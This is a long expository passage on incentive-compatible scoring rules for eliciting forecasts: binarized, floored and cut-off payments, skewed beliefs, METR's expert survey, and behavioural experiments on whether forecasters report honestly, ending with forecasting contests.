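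With this method, the forecaster still has to combine their own uncertainty about the outcome with the known odds of the draw into one chance of winning. For a yes-or-no event, Healy describes a way to avoid this. In each of 100 rows, the forecaster chooses between a prize if the event happens and a stated chance of the same prize, ranging from 1% to 100%. The researcher picks one row at random and gives the forecaster the option they chose there, so lying can only replace the option they prefer with a worse one. For a mean, the list works only if the forecaster treats an uncertain chance of winning as equal to its average.

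*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that paying in chances to win a prize also does not help when forecasters have a stake in the outcome. A farmer paid to forecast drought may value the prize more in a dry year, and will then overstate the chance of drought. Hossain and Okui cite a proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can solve this problem without full knowledge of the person's utility function.

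### The floor comes back

A chance can't fall below zero. If the loss exceeds *M*, no threshold can be above it, and the forecaster is certain to lose. The chance of winning is therefore

max(0, 1 − (*x* − *y*)²/*M*),

which is the quadratic rule with a floor at zero and a cut-off distance of √*M*. The forecaster again does best to ignore distant outcomes.

If METR had offered its experts chances of winning $50, with *M* at 1, the best report for the expert with a log-spread of 0.4 would still have been 1.46 instead of the honest 1.62. The only improvement is that 1.46 would have been best for every expert with that belief, whatever their attitude to risk. To make the honest report best, METR would have had to cap the ratio and raise *M*, which would have made the incentive as weak as under the flat quadratic rule paid in cash.

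Hossain and Okui's main theorem assumes that the loss always stays below the upper limit. They suggest that a researcher can set the limit high enough for this to hold in practice. A second theorem covers quantities with no ceiling. In its proof, the best report satisfies the same condition as under the floored cash payment. As *M* grows, this report approaches the true mean, as long as extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. If the belief is also symmetric, the best report is exactly the mean once *M* is large enough. But the required *M* depends on the belief, which the researcher can't see.

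Rules with unlimited penalties, such as the logarithmic rule, can't be converted into chances of winning a prize unless the researcher restricts which probabilities people may report. The bounded rule for the median is easy to convert, because its payment as a share of the maximum can serve as the chance of winning. Forecasters then do best by reporting their median, whatever their attitude to risk.

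### The first experiment

Hossain and Okui compared the binarized rule with the quadratic rule using cash payments. In the first of two experiments, 153 students at Hokkaido University saw the contents of an urn with 100 red, blue and black balls and reported the chance that a ball drawn at random would be, for example, red. They could find the correct answer by counting. After ten practice rounds, each student played one paid round under each rule. The quadratic rule paid 600 yen minus 800 times the squared error, so a student could lose up to 200 yen. The binarized rule either added 600 yen or took away 200. Students started with 1,000 yen, which covered the largest possible loss.

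With errors measured in percentage points, the squared gap between the report and the true probability averaged 106 under the binarized rule and 170 under the quadratic rule (p = 0.044). The typical errors, as root mean squares, were 10.3 and 13.0 points, a difference of less than three points. Hossain and Okui say reports were eight points closer to the truth under the binarized rule, but eight is the square root of the difference between the two averages. When the true probability rose by ten points, reports rose by 9.2 points under the binarized rule and 8.4 under the quadratic rule. Students who had seemed more risk-averse in an earlier task responded less to the true probability under the quadratic rule, but not under the binarized one.

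The analysis leaves out 30 of the 306 paid reports. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) report in *Replication* that the published article dropped the least accurate 5% of reports, and also any report more than 20 points off unless it lay between the truth and 50%. The second criterion keeps the large errors that risk aversion predicts and removes other large errors, which could make the binarized rule look better than it is. Hossain and Okui say their results hold under several other exclusion criteria.

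Erkal and colleagues repeated the urn task with 120 students in Melbourne, dropped nobody, and compared the two rules among students who had seen only one of them. Risk-averse students' average error was 15 points under the quadratic rule and 9 under the binarized rule. For the other students, the two rules did not differ significantly. Leaving out an urn with equal numbers of each color, the true probabilities were on average 32.5 points from 50%, while risk-averse students' reports were 19 points from 50% under the quadratic rule and 25 under the binarized rule. These students therefore shaded their answers toward 50% even under the binarized rule, where risk aversion gave them no reason to. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson later found in *Belief Elicitation* that explaining the binarized rule's incentives to people made their answers worse.

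Hossain and Okui's second experiment is closer to METR's case, because it elicited a mean. In each of 40 rounds, 62 students in Hong Kong saw ten analysts' forecasts of a fictitious company's earnings per share and predicted the true figure. The best answer was almost exactly the average of the ten forecasts. The binarized rule had an upper limit of 6, and the quadratic rule paid 90 points minus 25 times the squared error, with no floor. The squared gap between the prediction and the best answer averaged 0.21 under the binarized rule and 0.23 under the quadratic rule, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.31).

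Hossain and Okui take this as a sign that the binarized rule works well even with a limit as low as 6, but their experiment did not test skewed beliefs, such as those about repair times or speed-ups from AI, where the limit and risk aversion both distort the best report. The students' beliefs should have followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.9. Neither the limit nor risk aversion changes the best report for a symmetric belief like this, and a student who gave the best answer would have exceeded the limit only 0.6% of the time.

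## Do forecasters behave as the theory says?

The best reports worked out in earlier sections assume a forecaster who wants to earn as much as possible and can calculate how. Real forecasters may overlook a chance to profit from a false answer, or give a false answer when the truth pays best. Most experiments on this question ask students for the probability of an event. The researcher can show them an urn with known contents and so knows the honest answer.

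### Exploiting a bad rule takes practice

Nelson and Bessler (1989), in *Subjective Probabilities and Scoring Rules*, tested whether people take advantage of the linear rule, which is improper. They kept only subjects who valued money in direct proportion to its amount, so risk aversion could not explain a misreport. These subjects forecast probabilities over many periods. In the early periods, the linear rule and a proper rule produced similar forecasts. Later, forecasts under the linear rule became more extreme, as theory predicts, apparently once subjects had learned that exaggerating earned them more.

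Palfrey and Wang (2009), in *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, compared the linear rule with two proper ones. Their 48 Princeton students watched a replay of a game in which two players repeatedly chose green or red. One player did better when the colors matched and the other when they differed. The students saw five rounds of a pair's play and then forecast one player's next choice, round by round, making 35 forecasts each. Each rule was used with 16 students and paid up to $1 per forecast. Students could only report probabilities from 10% to 90%, because the logarithmic rule has an infinite penalty at zero.

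| Rule | Average distance of forecasts from 50% | Forecasts at the 10% or 90% limit | Rise in actual frequency per point of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (improper) | 19.4 points | 33.2% | −0.17 |
| Quadratic (proper) | 16.4 points | 19.6% | 0.30 |
| Logarithmic (proper) | 10.2 points | 2.5% | 0.31 |

The last column would be 1 for perfectly calibrated forecasts and 0 for uninformative ones. The students had some forecasting ability under both proper rules, but Palfrey and Wang detected none under the linear rule. When students under the linear rule gave green a chance of 10% or less, the player chose green 53% of the time.

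The linear rule pushed forecasts outward, but by less than the theory predicts. A risk-neutral student who gave green a 60% chance would have earned 52 cents on average by reporting 60% and 58 cents by reporting 90%, a difference of about $2 over 35 forecasts. Such a student should always report the most extreme forecast allowed, yet two thirds of the forecasts under the linear rule were less extreme. About 30% were exactly 50%, which is reasonable for someone with no idea of the outcome, but more than a third fell between 50% and the limit. Risk aversion could account for some of these. Schlag and colleagues point out that for someone with logarithmic utility, the linear rule gives the same incentives as the logarithmic rule, so honesty is best.

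The choice between proper rules mattered too. The quadratic and logarithmic averages differ by six points, and the linear and quadratic averages by three, with a standard error of more than two points on each. A wrong forecast of 90% paid students 19 cents under the quadratic rule but cost them four cents under the logarithmic rule, which may have made them more cautious.

Other comparisons are less favorable to the theory. In a 1966 experiment by Phillips and Edwards, which Schlag and colleagues summarize, the linear rule produced answers closer to the correct probabilities than the quadratic rule did. Healy and John Kagel ran the most recent test, which Healy describes in slides updated in March 2026. They put people in teams of two who had to agree on an answer by text chat, so that any plan to misreport would show up in the conversation. Of the first 30 or so people to face the linear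 rule, only one mentioned that exaggerating would pay, and that person's partner dismissed the idea. People answering alone reported 0% or 100% slightly more often under the linear rule than under other rules, but teams did not.

### Wrong answers under a right rule

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found the opposite failure. They used the binarized rule, which pays in chances of a prize and so makes honesty best whatever a person's attitude to risk. A computer picked either a red or a blue urn. The screen told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that it had picked the red one, such as two in ten, then asked them to state that chance. They did this in ten rounds for a prize of $8. Because the correct answer was on the screen, Danz and colleagues counted any other number as a false report.

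About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment. In all versions the instructions said, truthfully, that an accurate answer gave the best chance of winning. The versions differed in what else the students learned about the payment.

| What students learned about the payment | False reports, all questions | False reports, true chance not 50% | Of these questions, answers shifted toward 50% |
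|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every possible answer | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| A verbal description of how the draw works | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

The students who saw the chances of winning but had no calculator gave the fewest honest answers. Of these, 85% misreported at least once, compared with 50% of those who knew only that accuracy paid best, and their average false report was 17 points off. In a further version, students started out knowing only that accuracy paid best and then saw, after each round, the chance of winning that their answers had earned. The share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

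The reason may lie in the numbers on the screen. Suppose the true chance of red is 80%. An honest report has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. For a report of 70%, the chances are 91% and 51%. Reporting 70% lowers the average chance of winning from 84% to 83%, an expected loss of eight cents. It can still look like a good trade, because the student loses five percentage points in the likely case and gains 15 in the unlikely one. One student wrote afterward that staying near 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had picked.

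Risk aversion does not seem to be the cause, since students who avoided risk in a separate task were no more likely to misreport. The calculator, which did the averaging for students, removed the tilt toward 50% and cut false reports by about a quarter on questions where the true chance was not 50%. But students with the calculator still misreported on those questions about twice as often as students who had seen no numbers.

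### Behavioral incentive compatibility

Danz and colleagues conclude that a proof of honesty is not enough, and that a payment rule should also be *behaviorally incentive compatible*, meaning that it leads actual people to answer honestly. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, had asked a similar question two decades earlier. Danz and colleagues turn it into two minimum requirements that a researcher can test:

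1. People who know the incentives report truthfully more often than people who don't.
2. When people choose directly among the payments that the rule offers, with no mention of forecasts, most pick the one that the theory says is best.

The table shows that the binarized rule fails the first requirement. To test the second, Danz and colleagues offered 162 people the rule's menu of eleven pairs of lottery tickets, one red and one blue, and told them the chance that the red ticket would count. When that chance was 20%, half of them chose a pair closer to the middle than the one with the highest chance of winning, and another fifth chose a more extreme pair, so at most 30% chose the best pair. When the red ticket's chance was 30%, at most 43% did.

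The second requirement is hard to meet for any rule with flat incentives. Choosing the pair next to the best one lowers the chance of winning by only one percentage point, and nobody had told participants which pair was best. Failing the first requirement is harder to explain away, because it means only that information about the incentives should do no harm. The ordinary quadratic rule failed it too. On questions where the true chance was not 50%, students who knew the payments misreported 39.2% of the time, compared with 25.6% for students who didn't know them.

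False reports like these can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a 2007 experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund, in which men were more confident than women about their performance on an arithmetic task. They asked 142 students for the chance that they had ranked first in a group of four. When students did not see the payment details, men's answers were 15 points higher than those of women with the same performance, in line with the original study. When students did see the details, the gap was four points and no longer statistically significant. Men's beliefs started further from the middle, so shifting reports toward the middle changed men's answers more.

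This pull does not appear in every study. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, found that paying in chances of a prize made people report as though they were risk-neutral, as the theory predicts. Healy and Kagel's results also differ from those of Danz and colleagues. Under their version of the binarized rule, with the payment details on the screen, only 3% of people answering alone misreported a 60% chance, and 15% misreported a 50% chance. In Danz and colleagues' Pittsburgh experiment, students with full information misreported a 50% chance 25% of the time. Healy and Kagel then ran a version closer to the original with about 500 American adults online, and did not reproduce the earlier result.

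Healy lists several differences that might explain the disagreement. The Pittsburgh students clicked on a slider, which makes it easy to land near the intended number without hitting it exactly, while Healy and Kagel's participants typed theirs. The two experiments also used different illustrations of the questions and different payoff calculators. The easy questions in the chat experiment had answers of 50% and 60%, whereas the pull in Pittsburgh was strongest at 20% and 80%. The slider cannot fully explain the disagreement, though, because the Pittsburgh students who saw no payment details used the same slider and were far more accurate.

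### Questions about means and medians

Healy and Kagel's chat experiment comes closer to point forecasts than most because it also asked for means and medians. It had 307 participants from Ohio State University's pool of volunteers, each with a chance of an $8 bonus. Some faced the binarized rule, some a list of choices between two lotteries, and some knew only that honesty paid best.

Forecasters' main difficulty was the question itself. On one question about a mean that had a known correct answer, both members found it alone in 29 of 94 teams, one member did in 42, and neither did in 23, so about 53% of individual answers were right. On an easy question about a median, 69% to 84% of answers were right, depending on the payment method, and over 90% of forecasters got the 60% chance right under every method.

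The chats contain little sign of deliberate misreporting. Under the binarized rule, 12 teams tried out different answers to see what each would pay or talked about departing from their belief, but only two did depart from it. There were two such teams under the list of choices and none under the version without details. Teams mostly played with the payoff calculator when they didn't know the answer. One pair, asked for the average score on a hard quiz, settled on 40 because it "technically gives the best odds". In another pair, one member wrote that the mean of a spinner was 50 but proposed 60 anyway, and the partner agreed.

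Healy thinks payment details distract people from easy questions and may help them concentrate on hard ones. The group without details did as well as the others on the easy questions and worst on the hard ones. Danz and colleagues also asked harder questions, in which students had to update a probability after seeing balls drawn from the urn. Full information still made the answers worse, but by less. With it, about 33% of answers were more than 15 points from the correct one, compared with 25% to 28% in most of the other versions.

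The earnings experiment by Hossain and Okui, described in the previous section, is the cleanest test of a scoring rule for the mean. The students' predictions were about equally accurate under the binarized and quadratic rules.

### Does paying for accuracy help?

A flat fee might work as well as a scoring rule if people are honest under an improper rule and sometimes dishonest under a proper one. Sonnemans and Offerman tested this by asking students to estimate how much of each of 20 blue and yellow wheels of fortune was blue. Students could ask for up to 20 time-consuming spins before answering. Some earned more for accuracy under the quadratic rule, and others received a flat fee. The two groups put in similar effort and gave similarly good estimates.

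In a separate experiment, Sonnemans and Offerman measured how much the quadratic rule itself distorted answers. They showed 21 students runs of 20 coin tosses and asked how likely it was that the coin was a trick coin, which tended to repeat its last result. They also had each student choose among gambles with the same payments but known odds, and used these choices to correct the reports for attitudes to risk. The average report was 60.8%, or 60.3% after this correction, and the right answer was 45.9%. The error in the students' beliefs was about 30 times as large as the average distortion from the payment rule. The sample was tiny, and three of the 21 students made choices too inconsistent to use.

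Two larger comparisons give some support for paying forecasters. In a 2010 study, Gächter and Renner asked people to predict how much others would contribute to a common fund. Schlag and colleagues report that people paid for accuracy predicted better than unpaid people, and that their predictions were more closely related to their own contributions. The payment rule was not incentive compatible, so an imperfect rule did better than no payment. Schlag and colleagues add that the link between predictions and contributions was statistically weak and might have other causes. For instance, people may report low expectations of others to excuse their own selfish choices.

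Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2014) compared several paid methods with simply asking people. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the methods. The unpaid answers did not predict how people then behaved, while the answers under every paid method predicted it about equally well. Simply asking did better on a test of whether the probabilities people give to all the possible outcomes add up to 100%, and the quadratic rule did worst.

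Other studies disagree about whether payment improves accuracy. In two studies from 2010 and 2011 covered by Schlag and colleagues' survey, Hollard and colleagues found unpaid answers more accurate than answers under the quadratic rule, while Wang found them less accurate. The survey also reports a 2013 experiment in which answers were most accurate with imaginary money, less accurate with low stakes, and least accurate with high stakes. Answers were also most scattered with imaginary money. This pattern fits risk aversion, which matters more as the stakes grow, together with some carelessness when nothing is at stake.

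Schlag and colleagues suggest that incentives matter most in long or tedious tasks and when people have a reason to distort their answers. In a 1996 study by Offerman, Sonnemans and Schram, half the subjects said they would have reported different beliefs without the incentives, often an easier number. A professional who agrees to answer one interesting question is less likely to need incentives.

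### Explaining the rule better

Researchers who use the quadratic rule often tell people that the formula doesn't matter and that honesty is in their interest. Artinger, Exadaktylos and colleagues (2010), in *Applying Quadratic Scoring Rule transparently in multiple choice settings*, wanted people to see the incentives for themselves. They asked 120 participants to predict how others would divide a sum of money, by giving a probability to each of ten possible choices. A table split the payment into a reward for the probability placed on the choice that occurred and a cost for each probability placed elsewhere. Participants then answered three practice questions about payments, with up to four attempts at each.

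Only 52% would have passed all three questions on the first attempt, but after a few minutes of trial and error 96% got the last and hardest one right. The practice clearly taught people how the payment worked. The test did not measure whether their forecasts became more honest, and the Pittsburgh results give a reason to doubt that they did, since students there saw the payoffs and misreported more. The Pittsburgh calculator is better evidence that explanation helps. It showed the overall chance of winning, which an honest answer maximizes, and it reduced false reports. A table that lists the payment for each outcome separately may instead draw attention to the trade that misled the students.

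### Would anyone exploit a floor at zero?

None of the 23 comparisons in Schlag and colleagues' 2014 survey is between a quadratic rule that can charge the forecaster and the same rule with a floor at zero. The later experiments by Danz and colleagues and by Healy and Kagel don't make this comparison either. Palfrey and Wang use the word "truncation", but they mean their 10% and 90% limits on what students could report. Limiting reports is much safer than limiting payments because, although someone who believes 95% will report 90%, someone whose belief lies between the limits should still report it exactly.

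Hossain and Okui's earnings experiment comes closest to testing the effect of a floor, though by accident, because their binarized rule had a built-in floor and their quadratic rule had none. But the students' beliefs were symmetric, so the floor gave them no reason to change their answers.

The experiments with the linear rule are therefore the best guide to whether people would exploit a floor, and they suggest that few would on a first attempt. Under that rule, a student who believed 60% could gain six cents on a maximum payment of $1 simply by exaggerating, yet only a third of forecasts went to the limit. METR's floor offered most experts a smaller share of the maximum and was harder to exploit. For an expert with a log-spread of 0.4, the best misreport was worth 95 cents on a maximum of $50, or less than 2%. To find it, the expert had to work out the average of all the outcomes within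 1 of the answer, and about half of Healy and Kagel's participants could not find an ordinary mean. An expert with a log-spread of 0.6, however, could gain nearly 10% of the maximum, a stronger temptation than the linear rule offered.

METR's experts also differed from the students in ways that could make exaggeration either more or less likely. They made a single forecast and learned nothing about the result beforehand, whereas Nelson and Bessler's subjects needed many periods to learn to exaggerate. But 34 of the 88 were experts in economics, some of whom may have known about scoring rules, and METR printed the formula for anyone who wanted to do the calculation. Their stakes were also higher than the students', though a maximum of $50 or $100 is modest for a professional. The evidence on students can't show how much the average would have moved if a few experts had done the calculation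 well.

A distortion like the one in Pittsburgh could also occur under a floored rule, but it might not push forecasts in the direction that the theory of the floor predicts. The students there accepted a slightly lower payoff in the likely case to get a higher one in the unlikely case. A forecaster who did the same would try to avoid the outcomes that pay nothing, and so would move toward the long tail, which the floor gives a risk-neutral forecaster a reason to ignore. It is unclear how strongly a printed formula would have this effect, since it gives people more information than the verbal description of the draw did but much less than a running display of every payoff.

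Removing the floor so that people can lose money also has risks. In a 1973 experiment by Jensen and Peterson, summarized by Schlag and colleagues, people used poor strategies under rules that mixed gains with losses, although adding or subtracting a fixed sum should not change the best report. Offerman and Palley found that people who dislike losses more than they like gains report 50% too often under the standard quadratic rule, and that a version adjusted for this produced accurate answers. A floor might therefore improve some people's reports by removing the losses they fear, while giving others a reason to misreport.

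A floor also rules out the approach that worked best in Pittsburgh, where students saw no payment details and relied on the statement that an accurate answer gave them the best chance of winning. That statement is true under the binarized rule for a probability, but a researcher could not honestly make it under a floored rule for a mean, because it is false for anyone whose belief has a long enough tail. The researcher could still say that the payment is higher the closer the forecast is to the outcome, up to a limit, but this does not guarantee that reporting the mean is best.

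A researcher could test this directly and cheaply by filling an urn with 50 tokens marked 1, 30 marked 1.5 and 20 marked 3, and asking students for the mean, which is 1.55. One group would be paid under a quadratic rule with a maximum of $10, a cut-off distance of 1 and a floor at zero. Under this rule, a report of about 1.19 pays the most on average, and reporting the true mean pays $1.05 less. A second group would face the same rule without the floor and start with $30, enough to cover the largest possible loss on any report from 1 to 3. A third would get a flat fee, since some students would answer 1 or 1.5 because they misunderstood the question. If the floor matters in practice, the first group's reports should be lower than those of the other two groups. Repeating the task with feedback would show whether the gap grows as students learn.

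## When is a simpler rule the better choice?

METR chose its floored quadratic rule for simplicity, but forecasters still have to read a formula. A researcher could instead pay everyone the same fee, pay a fixed sum for any forecast that is close enough, or give a prize for the closest forecast. Each of these takes one sentence to explain. Theorists who study forecasters' effort as well as their honesty also see considerable merit in paying a fixed sum for forecasts within a cut-off.

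### Paying everyone the same

A flat fee gives the forecaster no financial reason to report the median or mode when asked for the mean, and the researcher knows the cost in advance. A flat fee fails when the forecaster has another reason to distort the answer, or when a good answer takes work, because the forecaster earns nothing extra for it.

In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), 53 academics predicted the results of experiments on cooperation with no pay tied to their accuracy, while 500 online workers did the same task for $2 each plus a bonus for accurate predictions. The researchers had also written directly to 71 people who had published on such experiments, and only six of them finished the task. Getting specialists to answer at all may be the harder problem, and a fee helps with that whatever formula is used to score their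 forecasts.

Paying for accuracy may also improve experts' forecasts less than other people's. DellaVigna reports in *Predicting Experimental Results* that measures of effort predict a forecaster's accuracy to some extent, and more strongly among non-experts.

### What a cut-off payment does to a skewed belief

Take the expert in METR's study whose belief about the ratio *S* is log-normal, with a median of 1.5 and a log-spread of 0.4. The belief's mean is 1.62 and its mode is 1.28. Suppose METR had offered $50 for any forecast within *d* of the result, and nothing otherwise.

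The expert wants the window from *x* − *d* to *x* + *d* to catch as much probability as possible. At the best report, the belief curve has the same height at both ends of the window, because otherwise the expert could gain by sliding the window toward the higher end. For a log-normal belief, two points have the same height when their product equals the square of the mode. So (*x* − *d*)(*x* + *d*) = mode², which gives

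*x* = √(mode² + *d*²).

| Distance allowed | Best report | Chance of winning with the best report | Chance of winning with the mean, 1.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 14% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 1.30 | 35% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 62% | 57% |
| 1 | 1.62 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 1.97 | 98% | 97% |

With a narrow distance, the expert reports something close to the mode. With a distance of 1.5, the expert reports a ratio above the mean of 1.62, because a window centered on the mean would include ratios near zero, which the expert considers almost impossible. The same belief can therefore produce a forecast of a 22% or a 49% time saving, depending on a distance that the researcher may have picked because it was a round number.

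With the cut-off payment at a distance of 0.5, an expert gives up about $2.50 on average by reporting the mean. Under METR's floored rule, the same expert would give up only 95 cents, so the cut-off payment creates a stronger incentive to report something other than the mean.

The researcher can't fix this by reshaping the payment. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) proves that the cut-off payment is essentially the only strictly consistent rule for the modal interval, so a researcher who wants to elicit that interval can choose only the distance and the size of the prize. A narrow distance also makes hits a poor measure of skill. Dearborn and Frongillo re-examined Heinrich's simulation of a distribution with a higher and a lower peak. With a fixed number of outcomes, the report with the most hits was more often near the lower peak, although the truly best report was near the higher one.

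For ratios, prices and durations, a better version is to pay if the forecast is within a stated *factor* of the outcome. A log-normal belief is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so the expert's best report is the median, 1.5, whatever factor the researcher allows. If that factor is also 1.5, the expert has a 69% chance of winning.

The advantage of a cut-off payment over every graded rule paid in cash is that the best report is the same for cautious and risk-seeking forecasters. They get either the full sum or nothing, so the best report is the one most likely to win.

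### Honest, but too weak to pay for research

An expert may have to run a survey or read twenty papers before having a belief worth reporting. Chen and Yu (2021) point out in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* that any proper rule gets experts to report a belief truthfully once they have formed it, but that the extra pay for a better-informed report may not cover the cost of getting informed.

Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg study this with a biased coin in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2021). An expert must forecast the chance that the coin lands heads tomorrow. The expert starts out thinking every bias is equally likely and can flip the coin today for a fixed cost per flip. After *n* flips with *k* heads, the expert's estimate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

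Suppose the payment is $10 × (1 − (outcome − *p*)²). The first flip moves the estimate from one half to either one third or two thirds, which adds 28 cents to the expert's average pay. The second adds 14 cents and the eleventh about one cent. If each flip costs a cent and the expert chooses the number of flips in advance, the expert stops at 11. Raising the maximum payment to $40 increases this to only 24 flips, because each new flip gives less information than the one before.

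The steeper rule $10 × (1 − 4(outcome − *p*)²) also gets the expert to flip 24 times, with a quarter of the maximum payment, but an expert who gives the actual outcome less than a 50% chance owes money. Neyman and colleagues rank proper rules by the precision they produce, after scaling each rule so that a report of 50% earns zero. Under that scaling, every rule they rank can leave the expert owing money in the same way, so their ranking doesn't show which rule is best for an experimenter who can't collect debts.

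Chen and Yu instead cap the average payment to an honest expert but not each single payment. This allows even the logarithmic rule, which is the best rule for the coin problem as the number of flips grows. For a broad class of other problems, in which each new piece of evidence changes the forecast only slightly, they find that the quadratic rule is best. Which rule best motivates research depends heavily on the assumed limits on payments, so theories that keep every payment between zero and a fixed maximum are worth examining closely.

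### Paying the whole budget for a close forecast

Wu (2024), in *Incentivizing Information Acquisition*, keeps to those limits, so the researcher can't charge the expert or exceed a fixed budget. The expert gets a signal that equals the true value plus random noise, and can reduce the noise by spending more on research. The researcher sees neither the signal nor the spending. Wu proves that, under a condition on the noise, no rule makes the expert more precise than a cut-off rule that pays the entire budget if the report is close enough to the true value and nothing otherwise. This holds for any attitude to risk and practically any cost of research.

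Wu assumes that the noise is symmetric with a single peak, and adds a condition on how fast its density curve falls. Wu defines the *elasticity* at a given error as the percentage by which the curve drops when the error grows by 1%. For a bell curve, the elasticity is the square of the error measured in standard deviations, so it is 0.25 at half a standard deviation, 1 at one and 4 at two.

If the expert becomes 1% more precise, the standard deviation shrinks by about 1%. The curve gets narrower and taller, which by itself raises its height everywhere by 1%. But any given error is now further out on the curve, which lowers the height there by a percentage equal to the elasticity. Small errors, whose elasticity is below 1, therefore become more likely, and large errors, whose elasticity is above 1, become rarer. Paying for small errors therefore rewards careful work, but extending payment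 to large errors also rewards sloppiness.

The researcher may still have to pay for some large errors, because an expert who rarely wins won't take the job. Wu's condition, "increasing elasticity above 1", means that once the elasticity has passed 1, it never falls as errors grow. The smallest of the large errors then do the least harm, so the researcher should pay for those and no larger ones, which gives a single interval around the report. Bell curves and most other standard noise distributions satisfy the condition. When a distribution doesn't, Wu shows that for some cost of research the researcher does better by not paying for a band of errors inside the cut-off and paying for a band outside it instead.

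When the noise follows a bell curve, the best distance is one standard deviation of the expert's final error, or more if the expert would otherwise refuse. The smaller the budget, the larger the best distance. Wu also extends the result to cases where the researcher has only a noisy measurement of the truth, as METR did, provided that all the noise follows bell curves.

With a $50 budget and a cut-off of one standard deviation, a 1% gain in precision adds about 24 cents to the expert's average pay, the most that any rule paying between $0 and $50 according to the error can add. The floored quadratic rule adds at most about 21 cents at any cut-off distance. If the expert's standard deviation is 0.6, an incentive-compatible quadratic rule stretched over a range of 5 adds about 1.4 cents.

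The cut-off payment does better partly because it spends more of the budget. That doesn't matter in Wu's main model, where the researcher has no use for leftover money, but it would matter to a researcher who could spend the savings on more participants. Wu treats that case separately, for a risk-neutral expert, and finds that a cut-off payment is again the cheapest way to reach a given precision if the noise follows a bell curve. For example, matching the 21 cents costs an average of $25 with a cut-off of about two thirds of a standard deviation, and $31 with the floored quadratic rule.

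### Why skewed beliefs fall outside the result

Li and colleagues also keep every payment between zero and a maximum, but the V-shaped rule is the one that rewards research most strongly in their paper. It amounts to a bet on whether the outcome will fall above or below the mean everyone expects before the research.

The two theories disagree because they require honest reporting for different sets of beliefs. Li and colleagues require that reporting the mean be a best answer for every possible belief, however lopsided. Wu starts from an expert who considers every value equally likely, or whose belief follows a bell curve, and who then receives a signal with symmetric noise. The expert's belief after the research is therefore symmetric too, so its mean, median and mode coincide and any cut-off payment elicits all three. Requiring honesty doesn't restrict the choice of cut-off payment in Wu's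 model, because the assumptions exclude the beliefs for which such a payment would fail to elicit the mean. Wu says that an arbitrary starting belief would generally call for a rule that changes with the outcome, and leaves that problem aside.

Wu's theorem doesn't support paying METR's experts for landing within 0.5 of *S*. It lends support to paying them for landing within a given factor of *S* if their beliefs about the logarithm of *S* are roughly symmetric, because the theorem's assumptions could then hold on the logarithmic scale. That rule would elicit each expert's median for *S*.

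The bet favored by Li and colleagues still rewards honest reports when outcomes are skewed, but the researcher needs to know the range of the outcome and the expected mean. It gives experts a much stronger incentive to do research than the quadratic rule does when the research is likely to change the forecast only a little. For example, with outcomes between 0 and 1 and a $50 maximum, if research will move the expert's mean from 0.5 to either 0.45 or 0.55, the bet adds $2.50 to the expert's average pay and the quadratic rule adds 12.5 cents. If research will move the mean to 0.25 or 0.75, the gains are $12.50 and $3.13. Li and colleagues prove that where the best rule adds a share *s* of the maximum payment, the quadratic rule may add only *s*², so the ratio between the two gains can grow without limit as *s* shrinks.

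### Why contests reward extreme forecasts

*Integrative Experiments* paid online workers bonuses by rank. For each prediction, the most accurate tenth received 50 cents, the next three tenths received 15, 4 and 1 cents, and the rest received nothing. The researchers ranked predictions by squared error, but for a single prediction, absolute error gives the same order. Because only the order determined the bonus, squared error did not give workers its usual incentive to report the mean.

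The forecasts that people report in a contest depend on who else is competing. In an example from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first has the better score only when the event doesn't happen, and so expects to win 20% of the time. By reporting 95% instead, the first would win whenever the event happens, and so would expect to win 80% of the time.

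When the closest forecast of a quantity wins, a forecaster may be able to improve the chance of winning by moving only slightly away from the mean. Suppose that three forecasters all know that an outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three report the mean, 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one reports just under 0.5 instead, that forecaster wins whenever the outcome is lower than the report, which is almost half the time.

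Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, work out what this leads to when many forecasters share the same belief about yes-or-no events. With enough forecasters, each one reports 0% or 100% on every event. The share who pick each combination of answers comes close to that combination's true probability, so if an event has a 70% chance, about 70% of the forecasters say it is certain. The average of these extreme forecasts would be nearly right, at least when everyone has the same information, but a researcher could not learn any one person's opinion from that person's report.

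People do play contests this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games. He modeled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 contest, who chose answers "to maximize my probability of winning" rather than to get each one right. The paper also warns that if researchers grade many language models on questions that depend on one event, such as an election, the top model is likely to be one that was overconfident in the right direction.

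Asking many questions doesn't always make honesty the best way to win a forecasting contest, though organizers often hope it will because luck averages out. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) show this in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. In their example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and the others know nothing and say 50%. The well-informed forecaster wins more often by reporting halfway between the truth and 50%. If the true chances are 90%, reporting 70% gives a better chance of winning than reporting anything close to 90% in a contest with 32 or more events. It lowers the forecaster's average score but also makes a bad total less likely, much as a basketball team with a big lead runs down the clock. Monroe and colleagues also find that two forecasters will be roughly honest if each has a real chance of winning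 and neither is sure what the other will say.

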